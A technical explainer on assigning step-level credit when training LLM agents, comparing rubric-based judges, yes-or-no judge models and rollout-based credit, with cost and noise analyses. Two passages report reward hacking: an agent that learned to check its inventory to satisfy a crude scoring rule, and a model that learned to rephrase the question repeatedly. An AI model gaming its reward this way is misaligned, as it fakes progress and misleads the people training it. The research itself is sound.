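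"Above average" is also relative to the group of attempts. Gandhi and colleagues describe a logged attempt that failed three of its five criteria but that training still reinforced because the other attempts in its group scored even worse. Its first two steps received the top quality score of 1 based on a single broad criterion, which the judge attributed to six of the seven steps. Evidence this thin is typical, since the median step has only one citation. Gandhi and colleagues tested the method by how well the trained agents performed, and they acknowledge that this does not show whether the credit went to the right steps.

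### One question about each step

Fan and colleagues judge steps without a list of criteria. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They give it the task, the first observation and the full log of the episode, and ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task. They did not train the model for this or give it any labelled steps.

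The question works like a short rubric. For ALFWorld, going to an unsearched place, picking up an object the task needs and using the right appliance all count as progress. Repeated steps, unnecessary returns and steps involving objects the task does not need do not count. Fan and colleagues write one question for each environment and keep it the same throughout training.

If *p<sub>i,k</sub>* is the model's answer for step *k* of attempt *i*, the credit is

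$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)},$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of attempts. The lower limit of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large credits when the scores are almost equal. The training code multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to the advantage from GRPO or a similar method. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a lookup that scores 0.90 gets a credit of +3.0 and a greeting that scores 0.05 gets −0.4. The same lookup would earn less in a group with better steps, because the mean would be higher. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues compare each step only with others of its kind, since the general comparison taught the agent to buy less.

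Unlike TRCA, DM-PRM does not pass credit back from later steps. A search that leads to a discovery ten turns later receives only the score the model assigns to the search itself. That score can still reflect the discovery, because the model's input includes the complete log.

The last line of that log also records whether the episode succeeded, so the scores could simply reflect the outcome. This does not seem to happen on ALFWorld, where the kind of step accounted for 39% of the variation in the scores and the outcome for 7%. Actions without effect also scored equally low in successful and failed episodes. The WebShop question, however, includes an instruction to use the outcome and count opening the purchased product as right if the purchase was correct. The method as built therefore still relies on an outcome checker, though it helps when successes are rare.

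Fan and colleagues also tested a much simpler scorer, replacing the model's answer with a rule that gave 0 to invalid actions, actions without effect and exact repeats, and 1 to everything else. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory more often, which satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task, and it finished training little better than it had started. This was a single run with a crude rule, and the rules in TRCA also check the details of the task, so the result is not direct evidence against them. But it shows that an agent can quickly learn to exploit criteria that describe the form of a useful step but not its purpose.

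### Fixed and regenerated rubrics

TRCA and DM-PRM use the same criteria throughout training, while DRACO generates new ones for every group of attempts. Gandhi and colleagues compared the two approaches. For the fixed criteria, a language model read 720 attempts by the untrained agent on AppWorld's 90 training tasks and produced 21 general criteria, such as not printing passwords, fetching every page of a list and stopping once the task is complete.

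The agent's pass rate on the rubric's criteria reached the mid-90s within about 25 training updates. *EvoRubrics* describes this saturation, which is especially damaging for step credit. If all the verdicts on a trajectory agree, every step has the same quality and the judge's citations make no difference. The share of trajectories whose verdicts all agreed rose from 24% in the first ten updates to 92% in the last 25 with the fixed rubric, and from 30% to 57% with regenerated rubrics. Consistent with this, step credit added more to the agent's final score when the rubrics were regenerated.

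The regenerated criteria were also much more specific. Of 6,245 distinct criteria, 84% appeared for only one task. For the task of following every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists, the criteria included using only the user's own playlists and removing duplicate artists first. A fixed list shared by 90 tasks cannot include such details, and agents often get them wrong. Attempts failed 26.7% of the applicable regenerated criteria, compared with 5.5% of the fixed ones. Agents trained on regenerated rubrics still passed 91.3% of the fixed criteria, so little seems to have been lost.

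Developers can read a fixed rubric before training, correct it, and compare its scores from different months. Regenerated criteria, by contrast, depend on which attempts the judge saw. When Gandhi and colleagues compared the criteria the same judge had written for two attempts at one task, fewer than half matched. Some of this variation is intentional, because different attempts fail in different ways, but it also means the same behaviour can earn different credit at different times. The researchers did not measure how much this affects training.

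Regenerating criteria also requires a model that can write good ones at every update. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by having the agent's own model redo the judge's work. Using the judge's criteria, the model matched 89.4% of the judge's verdicts, while passing everything would have matched 72.0%. The criteria it wrote itself reproduced only about a fifth of the judge's, whereas those the judge wrote for a second attempt at the same task reproduced 43%. Applying a good rubric is evidently easier than writing one, which favours TRCA's approach of using a strong model once and simple code from then on.

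### What each method sees and what stays fixed

These choices determine which changes in the environment a method can detect.

| | TRCA | DRACO | DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What scores the step** | Code that applies written rules | A language model judge | A yes-or-no question model |
| **What it reads** | The task, the situation before the step, the action and the next observation | The instructions and the whole record | The task and the whole record |
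| **Use of the outcome** | Hidden from the rules, added separately in training | None | Stated in the record, and added separately in training |
| **Fixed before training** | The rules and the code that reads observations | The judge, its instructions and the credit formula | The model, the question and the way of comparing steps |
| **Renewed during training** | Which conditions the agent has already met | The criteria and the cited steps | The average score that each step is compared with |

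In the refund example, TRCA would have rules for the old tool, including which arguments a valid refund call needs, and these rules would stay the same after the update until someone rewrote them. The question in DM-PRM would also stay the same, but the log given to the model would include the new tool's replies. DRACO would generate its next criteria from attempts that had failed for lack of an authorisation code, so it could add a criterion about getting one. The lookup could still keep its credit under any of these methods, because it would still return accurate order details and a judge could treat checking an order before paying a refund as good practice.

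## Whether credit should mean a correct step or a step that helps this agent

Rollout credit depends on what one particular policy does after the step, while rubric credit usually reflects whether the step was correct by a standard that would be the same for any agent. Both could therefore be accurate if a judge still credited the lookup after the refund tool's update but resampled rollouts gave it no credit. The two can differ even when the environment stays the same.

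Research on mathematical reasoning defines a correct step fairly exactly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so judging them on their own makes little sense, and the task becomes finding the first wrong step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) add that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not depend on which model continues it.

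### Right steps that earn nothing and wrong steps that earn credit

Suppose the old refund tool accepts any amount up to the price the customer paid. If the agent enters more than that, the tool rejects the request with an error message that includes the price. Customers often remember a price that is too low, so copying the amount from the message is risky. A weak agent always leaves the order number out of the refund call, so all its refunds fail. A strong agent fills in the call properly, reads error messages and tries again. With invented success rates, the credit for two different steps might look like this:

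| Step | Is it right? | Agent | Success after the step | Success after copying the amount | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | Yes | Weak | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Looks up the order | Yes | Strong | 95% | 60% | +0.35 |
| Enters too high an amount | No | Weak | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Enters too high an amount | No | Strong | 95% | 60% | +0.35 |

The weak agent can't build on a correct step, so it gets no credit for taking it. The strong agent gets as much credit for a typing error as for the lookup, because both lead it to the true price. If the shop cares only about the final refund, +0.35 accurately measures what the error contributed. If the shop also objects to agents requesting too much money, its outcome checker is incomplete, and a rubric could include a rule against such requests.

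The agent learns nothing from most repaired mistakes, and their credit is about zero or below. They look like good steps only if a developer leaves out the subtraction and uses the success rate itself as the credit, a common practice in mathematics.

Many steps in agent tasks are hard to call right or wrong. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal. In an ALFWorld episode that *TrajEvolve* (2026) analyses, the agent opened two drawers before it found the knife it needed. The task remained solvable without those visits, so four valid actions received no credit. But an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has to look somewhere, and a rubric that credits exploration could count the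 same actions as progress.

The definition also affects which step gets the blame for a failure. Suppose the refund agent copies a wrong order number at step 2 and issues the refund at step 6 without checking it. A search for the first error picks step 2. *Causal Agent Replay* picks the latest step at which a new choice would still change the result, because resampling an early step also reruns everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. If the agent sometimes checks the number before issuing the refund, this method picks step 6.

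Developers can also ask a judge which steps contributed to the outcome. Gandhi and colleagues ask which steps were "causally responsible" for a verdict. In *My FAULT* (2026), a judge marks the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned a failure into a success. These answers are predictions, which developers can check only by replaying episodes.

### The same solutions with two kinds of label

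The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the two approaches on a large scale in mathematics. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions in two ways:

- **Continuations.** A model continued the solution eight times from each step. The step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.
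- **A judge.** Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, checked each paragraph in turn and stopped at the first error.

They trained a process reward model on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 solutions with human labels. They then gave all three models two tests. ProcessBench contains solutions that people have checked, and a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step, and *b* is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, its score is

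$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The other test was best-of-eight selection. A Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the process reward model picked one. The score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Easiest problems (GSM8K) | Hardest problems (Omni-MATH) | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
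| Eight continuations per step | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| 72B judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Humans | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

On ProcessBench, training on human labels gave the best average results and training on continuations the worst, but the results differed greatly between easy and hard problems. Training on continuations gave the best results on GSM8K, which consists of elementary problems. On the harder Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuations passed only 54.4% of the flawless solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if the model running the continuations often failed on hard problems and therefore marked correct steps as wrong.

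In best-of-eight selection the order reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test ignoring the reasoning. When they checked solutions with correct answers by hand, they found that many contained a wrong step, especially on harder problems. A model that detects such steps gives these solutions low scores and may pick one with a wrong answer instead. Training on continuations teaches a model to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, which is what best-of-eight rewards, but leaves it poor at detecting flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, a model trained on an open dataset of continuation labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

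However, the reversal is small, with only one point separating the three models. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, better than any of them. The scoring rule also disadvantaged continuations because it multiplied the scores of all the steps. If a solution has a 90% chance of success after each of five steps, the product is 0.59, although the chance of success is still 0.90. Using only the last step's score worked better for models trained on continuations, so their advantage in this test was probably larger than the table shows.

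The labels from continuations did badly on ProcessBench, but ProcessBench tests for finding incorrect steps, which continuations were never meant to measure. The labels also left out the subtraction that turns a success rate into credit. The Qwen researchers did not use any of these models for reinforcement learning, so the results are good evidence that the two kinds of label differ, but not about which one trains a better agent.

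They also combined the continuation and judge labels by keeping only the solutions for which both methods put the first error at the same step or found no error. About 40% of the solutions remained. On ProcessBench, a model trained on this smaller set clearly beat the one trained on continuations alone and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-eight scores barely changed. After further work with more data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered labels scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-eight.

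Agreement between two such different methods is a good sign that a label is accurate. But the filter discards many of the solutions in which a step was correct but not useful, or useful but not correct, such as those where the model failed to build on a right step or repaired a wrong one. The filter therefore makes error detection more reliable but doesn't show whether an agent needs credit for correct steps or for helpful ones.

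### Correcting for the model that ran the continuations

Some later work treats the continuing model's influence as noise and tries to remove it. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation labels from four models with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from problems the continuing model rarely solved. Labels from a capable Qwen model also put the first error too late, mainly on problems the model usually solved, where it could repair the mistake and carry on.

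Their correction uses the model's success rate on the whole problem. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the share of continuations from step *t* that succeed, and let *SC(q)* be the share of attempts at question *q* that succeed from the beginning. The corrected score is

$$\hat c_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\, 1\right).$$

If a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time and still succeeds 40% of the time after a certain step, that step scores 1. The step also scores 1 for a strong model that succeeds 90% of the time in both cases. Dividing by the baseline success rate has part of the effect of subtracting it in rollout credit, since both compare the success rate after the step with the baseline. However, the score is capped at 1, so a step cannot earn extra credit for improving the model's chances.

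Ding and colleagues applied this correction near the first step from which every continuation failed, and left out problems that the model rarely solved. They trained a process reward model on 101,000 samples labelled by a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on human labels. Much of the weakness of continuation labels can evidently be corrected without a judge.

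Xie and colleagues use a judge, mainly to deal with mistakes that are later repaired. It reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrected the one being labeled. If so, that continuation counts as a failure. This raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Letting the trained model revise labels that differed strongly from its own scores raised it to 57.4. One example solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The model trained on uncorrected labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the judge's corrections lowered the score to 42.6.

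Labeling every repaired mistake as a failure is clearly an improvement for a tool that finds errors, but it may remove information that is useful for training an agent. An agent that reliably catches its own arithmetic mistakes loses little by making them, and the label exaggerates that loss.

### Why training may need credit that depends on the agent

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it changes the policy in the direction that raises its expected result fastest. If *J(π)* is the success rate of policy *π*, that direction is

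$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The formula measures a step's quality only by its advantage under the current policy, *A<sup>π</sup>*. Credit is therefore partly meant to depend on the policy, and the correct advantage for the weak agent's lookup is zero.

The drawback is that this direction is best only until the weak agent can issue refunds. The lookup's advantage then becomes positive, and later updates can reinforce it, but only if the agent still looks up orders now and then. If it has almost stopped by that time, it may take a long while to rediscover the step. Rubric credit could keep the agent looking up orders in the meantime.

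Credit for correctness can also lead to the best policy, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition. An agent that learns to maximise its total step reward from each point to the end of the episode will also get the best final results if and only if every action that maximises this total also maximises the expected final result. Individual scores can therefore be wrong without doing harm, as long as the totals still favour the right actions. A tie can do harm, because the agent may settle on the worse of two actions with the same total.

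### Letting another policy run the continuations

Developers don't have to use the agent in training for the continuations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantages of *any* policy, used as step rewards, lead to the same best policy as the final result does. The reason is easiest to see when each action fully determines the next state. If *μ* is the policy that runs the continuations, the advantage of a step is the change in *μ*'s chance of success. Over an episode of *T* steps these changes add up to

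$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t)\bigr] = R - V^{\mu}(s_1),$$

where *R* is the final result, which takes the place of the last value. Since *V<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>)* is the same for every attempt at the task, the total differs from the result only by a constant. A poor choice of *μ* moves credit between steps but can't make a failed episode worth more than a successful one.

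Raw success rates don't have this property. Adding them up rewards the agent again for every step it spends in a promising situation. Jia and colleagues constructed a case where the best policy under such rewards falls short of the true best by at least a third of the maximum result. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model with raw success rates from a strong policy, it learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, since the strong policy could still solve it from there.

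Having the same best policy doesn't mean that an agent will learn equally fast from every *μ*. Setlur and colleagues add the other policy's advantages, with a weight, to the usual credit from the final result. They show that *μ* helps most if its success rates clearly distinguish the agent's possible actions and it doesn't rank them very differently from the agent itself. One way to build such a policy is to let the agent try *K* times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this succeeds with probability

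$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 40% after another. The chances of at least one success in four attempts are 59% and 87%, so the gap grows from 20 to 28 points. With 32 attempts, both chances are almost 100% and the gap nearly disappears. In experiments on guiding a small model's search for solutions, four attempts worked better than either two or 32.

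The other policy can be weaker than the agent. Continuations by a 9-billion-parameter model were more useful for a 27-billion-parameter model's search than the larger model's own continuations. In reinforcement learning, step rewards from a separate policy raised accuracy by more than 7 points compared with outcome scores alone, and the agent reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many training samples.

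There is less evidence from agents that use tools. In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) had a fixed model run the continuations in WebShop and used the results to choose between two actions. The choice matched a hand-written scoring of the shop's pages in up to 82% of cases, and the most accurate choices came from using the model that was best at the task.

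Choosing a very capable policy would not make the two meanings of credit agree, because such a policy would also repair mistakes. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) connects correctness with the success rates of an ideal policy, which it assumes is more likely to take a right step than a wrong one when everything so far is correct. But success rates would reveal correctness only if the policy built perfectly on right steps and never recovered from wrong ones, and real models do neither.

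### Which credits go out of date as the agent improves

An agent that has learned to correct wrong amounts loses less by skipping the lookup. If refunds now succeed 95% of the time with the lookup and 90% without it, the lookup's credit has fallen from +0.50 to +0.05. A developer who uses the old figure directly in an update pushes the agent towards the lookup ten times too hard.

Jia and colleagues' result suggests a safer way to use old measurements. The agent's old success rates were 50% before the choice, 75% after the lookup and 25% after copying. Suppose the training code gives the agent a reward equal to each change in these old rates, and credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. If the agent looks up the order and succeeds, it receives 0.25 at the choice and another 0.25 by the end. If it copies the details and succeeds, it loses 0.25 at the choice but gains 0.75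 by the end. Both total 0.50, so the outdated rates do not permanently favour the lookup.

This fits the experiments of Setlur and colleagues. Within a few updates, the agent in training outperformed the fixed policies its step rewards were based on, yet the rewards kept helping. They expected updating those policies during training to help more, but did not test it. The guarantee also requires accurate scores in every situation the new agent reaches. Saved continuations cover only the situations the old agent reached, and a process reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

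Judgments of correctness do not become outdated in this way. The number 481 is not prime, whichever agent is being trained, and a command that the refund tool cannot parse stays invalid as long as the tool is the same. A model trained to recognise correct steps can still lose accuracy as the agent changes, so *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends testing process reward models while an agent trains to maximise their scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise argues for evaluating them by their effect on the policy's learning.

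Rubrics also contain advice that is right only for some agents. A criterion such as "check the amount twice before issuing a refund" makes sense for an agent that often misreads numbers, but once the agent stops doing so, the criterion rewards a wasted turn in every episode.

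## How much noise and computation each method brings

Rollout credit takes a lot of computation because each continuation ends in either success or failure, so estimating a success rate requires many continuations. A judge can score a step in a single call, but calling it again mostly repeats any mistake it made the first time.

### How many continuations one step needs

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability *p* after a certain step. The result of one continuation is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *K* independent continuations has the variance

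$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Rollout credit is the difference between two such averages, one for the action taken and one for the alternative. Subtracting one from the other does not cancel their noise. The variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_a - \hat p_{a'}) = \frac{p_a(1-p_a) + p_{a'}(1-p_{a'})}{K}.$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) has its maximum of ¼ when the success rate *p* is one half. Near that rate, the variance of the difference is about 1/(2*K*). Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

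Now suppose a step raises the success rate from 45% to 55%, an effect Δ of 0.1. The estimated difference roughly follows a normal distribution, which falls on the correct side of zero 95% of the time if the true effect is 1.645 standard errors. This requires

$$K \ge \frac{1.645^2}{2\Delta^2} \approx \frac{1.35}{\Delta^2},$$

or about 135 pairs of continuations for an effect of 0.1. That only establishes whether the step helped or hurt, and says little about how much.

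| Effect of the step | Pairs for the right sign 95% of the time | Continuations for one step | Continuations for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 34 | 68 | 2,040 |
| 0.10 | 135 | 270 | 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 541 | 1,082 | 32,460 |

Continuations from late steps are short, so the average one covers about half of a 30-step episode. Crediting the steps of a single episode with 8,100 continuations still takes as many turns as running roughly 4,200 complete episodes. With eight pairs per step, the estimate of a 0.1 effect would have the right sign only about 65% of the time, and with 32 pairs about 79%. The lookup in the refund example was much easier to credit because its effect was 0.50.

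When *p* is close to zero, the variance is smaller, but the differences are usually smaller too, so rare success doesn't make the problem easier. For the untrained refund agent, whose success rate rises from 2% to 4% with the lookup, the same calculation gives about 390 pairs.

*VinePPO* compares states, which takes about half as many continuations as comparing actions for the same *K*, because the estimate after one step is also the estimate before the next. But the differences between states are smaller. If the agent takes an action half of the time, a difference of 0.1 between actions is a difference of only 0.05 between states, which takes four times as many continuations to detect.

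Training does not need this precision at every step. An update adds up the credit from thousands of steps, and random errors tend to cancel, which is why Li and colleagues could train an agent with a single fork from each selected step. A developer needs the large numbers of rollouts to tell whether one particular step helped. Because small effects take so many rollouts to detect, most of the credit for them in any single update is noise.

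### How quickly the estimates settle on short problems

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, measured this noise on GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems. They ran 32 continuations from each partial solution and used the average reward as the reference value. They then drew 20 smaller samples of each size and compared the value estimated from each sample with the reference. They also checked how often the change in value between two neighbouring points had the same sign in the smaller sample as in the reference. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an error in the value is twice the error in the success rate.

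| Continuations per state | Mean error in the value | As an error in the success rate | Same sign as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 74.4% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 92.3% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 94.8% |

Eight continuations look sufficient here, but the problems are short, with answers of at most 256 tokens and no tools. The model also solves most of them, and success rates near 100% are less noisy than rates near one half. The larger samples' errors are understated too, because the samples come from the same 32 continuations as the reference. And the error falls faster between four and eight continuations than random sampling can easily explain, since sampling alone would have reduced it only to about 0.15. The table is a rough guide to this setting and doesn't change the estimate of 135 pairs for a 0.1 effect.

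Jia and colleagues also reduce credit that could easily be noise. If *d* is the measured change in value and *u* is an upper bound on its variance, the credit is

$$d \cdot \frac{d^2}{d^2 + u}.$$

When each result is 0 or 1, *u* is 1/(2*K*), the same worst case as above. With eight continuations, it equals 0.0625. A measured change of 0.50 then shrinks to 0.40 (80% of its size), and a change of 0.10 shrinks to 0.014 (14%). This removes a lot of false credit, but it also shrinks small real effects, so the credit is no longer right on average.

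With a fixed budget of sampled answers, measuring more points makes each measurement less accurate. With 32 answers per problem, the model reached 89.1% accuracy when all 32 started from the beginning, 90.3% with eight from each of four points, and 89.9% with four from each of eight points. These are averages over five short training runs, and the differences are small.

A faster version of the method avoids some unnecessary continuations by first running four from each point and adding another four only if the results differ. This made generating the continuations 1.76 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Stopping early introduces a slight bias, because the number of continuations depends on the results of the first four.

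### Giving both branches the same luck

An ordinary fork compares two runs that differ in more than the step. The refund agent might mistype the amount in the run with the lookup and type it correctly in the run without it. The difference in results then reflects the typing more than the lookup. Such accidents cancel out over enough pairs, but TWICE, a method from Surio and colleagues, removes many of them directly.

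TWICE relies on a particular way of sampling text. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. The sampler adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness is now in those numbers. Given the same numbers, the same text and the same replies from its tools, the agent will do the same thing again. To credit a step, the training system does the following:

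1. It runs the original episode and labels each set of random numbers by turn, line and position in the line.
2. It returns to the step and samples an alternative from the same policy, using new random numbers.
3. It carries out the alternative and lets the policy finish the episode, using the original random numbers for all later turns.
4. It subtracts the result of this second run, the "twin", from the original result.

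The random numbers need labels because the alternative may be longer or shorter than the original step. If the system used the numbers in order, one extra word would change which number every later word gets. With labels, the two runs use matching numbers again from the next turn, and often from the next line.

Sharing the random numbers does not bias the credit. Each run on its own is still an ordinary sample of what the policy does, provided that no set of numbers appears twice within it. The average of a difference is also the difference of the averages, even when the two results depend on each other. If *R* is the original result and *R′* the twin's, the dependence affects only the variance:

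$$\operatorname{Var}(R-R') = \operatorname{Var}(R)+\operatorname{Var}(R')-2\operatorname{Cov}(R,R') = (1-\rho)\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(R)+\operatorname{Var}(R')\bigr].$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two results. It is 0 for independent runs and 1 if the results always match. Surio and colleagues measured an average of 0.57 for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, so the variance fell to 43% of its value for independent runs. With that correlation, the earlier example would need about 58 pairs instead of 135.

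The saving is greatest for steps that barely affect the outcome. If the refund agent words its greeting differently, the twin will usually make the same later choices as the original and end the same way, so the greeting gets a credit of exactly zero. Two independent runs with a 50% success rate would end differently half of the time, giving the greeting a credit of +1 or −1 by chance. In the search experiments, *ρ* was 0.72 for decisions with an effect below 0.05 and 0.21 for those with an effect above 0.4.

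### Fewer wrong signs and fewer tokens

To check how accurately each method assigns credit, Surio and colleagues stopped training halfway and examined 1,036 decisions on questions that require several searches. They ran 128 continuations per decision to estimate its true advantage, then counted how often each method gave the wrong sign to an advantage of at least 0.05. The ordinary forks follow the method of Li and colleagues. The *VinePPO* figures use two continuations per state instead of the original default of nine.

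| Method | Wrong-sign credit | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary forks | 21.7% | 1.70 |
| *VinePPO*, two continuations per state | 18.6% | 3.20 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 1.70 |

During training, 93% of TWICE's pairs avoided the wrong sign, but this includes the 71% that tied and so received zero credit. Another 22% pointed the right way, and 7% pointed the wrong way. For ordinary forks, 48% tied, 30% pointed the right way and 22% pointed the wrong way. A tie leaves the policy unchanged, while a wrong sign pushes it in the wrong direction. TWICE gave the right sign less often than ordinary forks, but it was right about three times for every time it was wrong, compared with 1.4 times for ordinary forks.

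The same pattern appeared in a small artificial search task where the researchers could calculate the true advantages. With one pair, and ties settled by a coin toss, both methods got the sign of the advantage right in 56–57% of cases. With 16 pairs, TWICE was right in 89% of cases and independent pairs in 76%. When there are few pairs, sharing random numbers mostly turns wrong signs into ties, and the benefit grows with more pairs.

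The reference values in the larger test are also noisy. They came from 64 continuations at each of two states, so their standard error can reach 0.09, which is larger than the smallest effects counted. Some of the signs counted as wrong may therefore be errors in the reference. This noise affects every method in the table, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 21.7% versus 6.9%.

TWICE adds 0.70 tokens for every token that GRPO generates, and VinePPO adds 2.20. On eight H100 GPUs, training a 3-billion-parameter model took about 11 hours with GRPO, 17 with TWICE and 29 with VinePPO. Agents trained with TWICE answered more questions correctly than those trained with ordinary forks at the same token budget.

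Part of the saving comes from choosing where to run twins. The system favours steps where it predicts that the results will differ and where little of the episode remains, and it gives the chosen steps more weight to keep the average right. It also skips the twin when the alternative matches the original step. The share of alternatives that matched rose from 5% early in training to 29% at the end, because a trained policy repeats itself more.

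All of this depends on tools giving the same reply to the same request, from a cache if necessary. A fixed collection of documents does this, and Surio and colleagues treat ALFWorld and WebShop as repeatable given the same seed and actions. If the shop's lookup tool timed out in one run but not the other, the two runs would no longer share the same randomness. The credit would still be right on average, but noisier. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, *ρ* fell from 0.57 to 0.36. It also fell in longer episodes, from 0.57 to 0.50 when the agent could search eight times instead of four. Neither result is strong evidence about tasks with dozens of steps, where small differences have far more time to grow.

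### What a judge costs

A judge avoids nearly all of this computation. Fan and colleagues scored every step of 128 episodes in each of 150 rounds of ALFWorld training. The scoring took 7 to 13 seconds a round, or 0.8% to 1.7% of the training time, and the commercial model cost about $19 for the whole run. The runs finished 8–14% sooner than those with GRPO alone because the agents learned to complete their tasks in fewer steps.

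At that price, scoring all the steps of a 30-step episode costs about a tenth of a cent. Running just eight continuations from each step would require 240 continuations, which together have about as many turns as 124 complete episodes.

The low price depends on the type of judge. Fan and colleagues used a model that returns only probabilities. On four collections of flawed reasoning and failed tasks, it cost between $0.06 and $0.73 per thousand items and took about 0.3 seconds per item. Claude Sonnet 5, a general language model, cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per thousand items and took 7 to 10 seconds per item. If a judge cost fifty times as much per step, the bill for the ALFWorld run would rise from $19 to about $950. TRCA has no language-model cost per step during training, because it uses a language model only to write its rules beforehand.

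### How often a judge agrees with people and with itself

Saving computation helps little if the verdicts are wrong. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, tested a judge that scored mathematics solutions during training. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each problem by comparing correct and flawed solutions. The judge, an open model with 20 billion parameters, decided whether a solution met each criterion and matched each verdict to a step.

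Two of the researchers did the judge's task for 664 criteria across 100 solutions. The judge agreed with them on whether the solution met the criterion in 89.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge and the researchers both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

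Crediting a step correctly requires both decisions to be right. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, the judge and the researchers would agree on both decisions for only about 72% of the criteria. That is still a useful signal. Mathematics solutions with numbered steps are probably easier to judge than an agent's work with unfamiliar tools.

Xie and colleagues then had the judge assess ten of the solutions ten times each. Its verdicts on the criteria agreed with one another 98.3% of the time, and its choices of step agreed 99.7% of the time. Its judgments therefore differed from people's far more often than they differed between repeated calls. A majority vote over many calls could correct the few verdicts that vary, but most of the differences from people's judgments would remain.

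### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge's scores are on the same scale as success rates. Its average score for a step is off by a bias *b*, and single scores vary around that average with variance *σ*². For *m* independent calls to the judge and *K* pairs of continuations near a success rate of one half, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{judge: } b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad\qquad \text{continuations: } \frac{1}{2K}.$$

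More continuations reduce the whole error in the second formula. More calls reduce only the second part of the first, and *b*² stays.

For example, the refund agent's search of a help page it does not need has a true effect of zero. A judge might give it +0.2 on average, because reading the documentation is usually sensible, with scores that vary by 0.1 from call to call. One call would then have a typical error of 0.22, and averaging a hundred calls would reduce it only to 0.20. One pair of continuations has a typical error of 0.71. Averaging ten pairs gives about the same error as one judge call, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.07.

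For a single step, a slightly biased judge can easily be more accurate than a handful of continuations. Training changes the comparison because the same kind of step recurs. If the agent searches the help page in 1,000 episodes and each search gets one pair of continuations, the continuations' average error is about 0.02. The judge's average error is still 0.2, and its bias pushes the agent towards the useless search in every update.

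Continuations are unbiased only if the replay and the outcome checker are sound. If the shop's checker ignores the order number, running more continuations won't correct the error, just as calling a judge more times won't correct the judge's bias.

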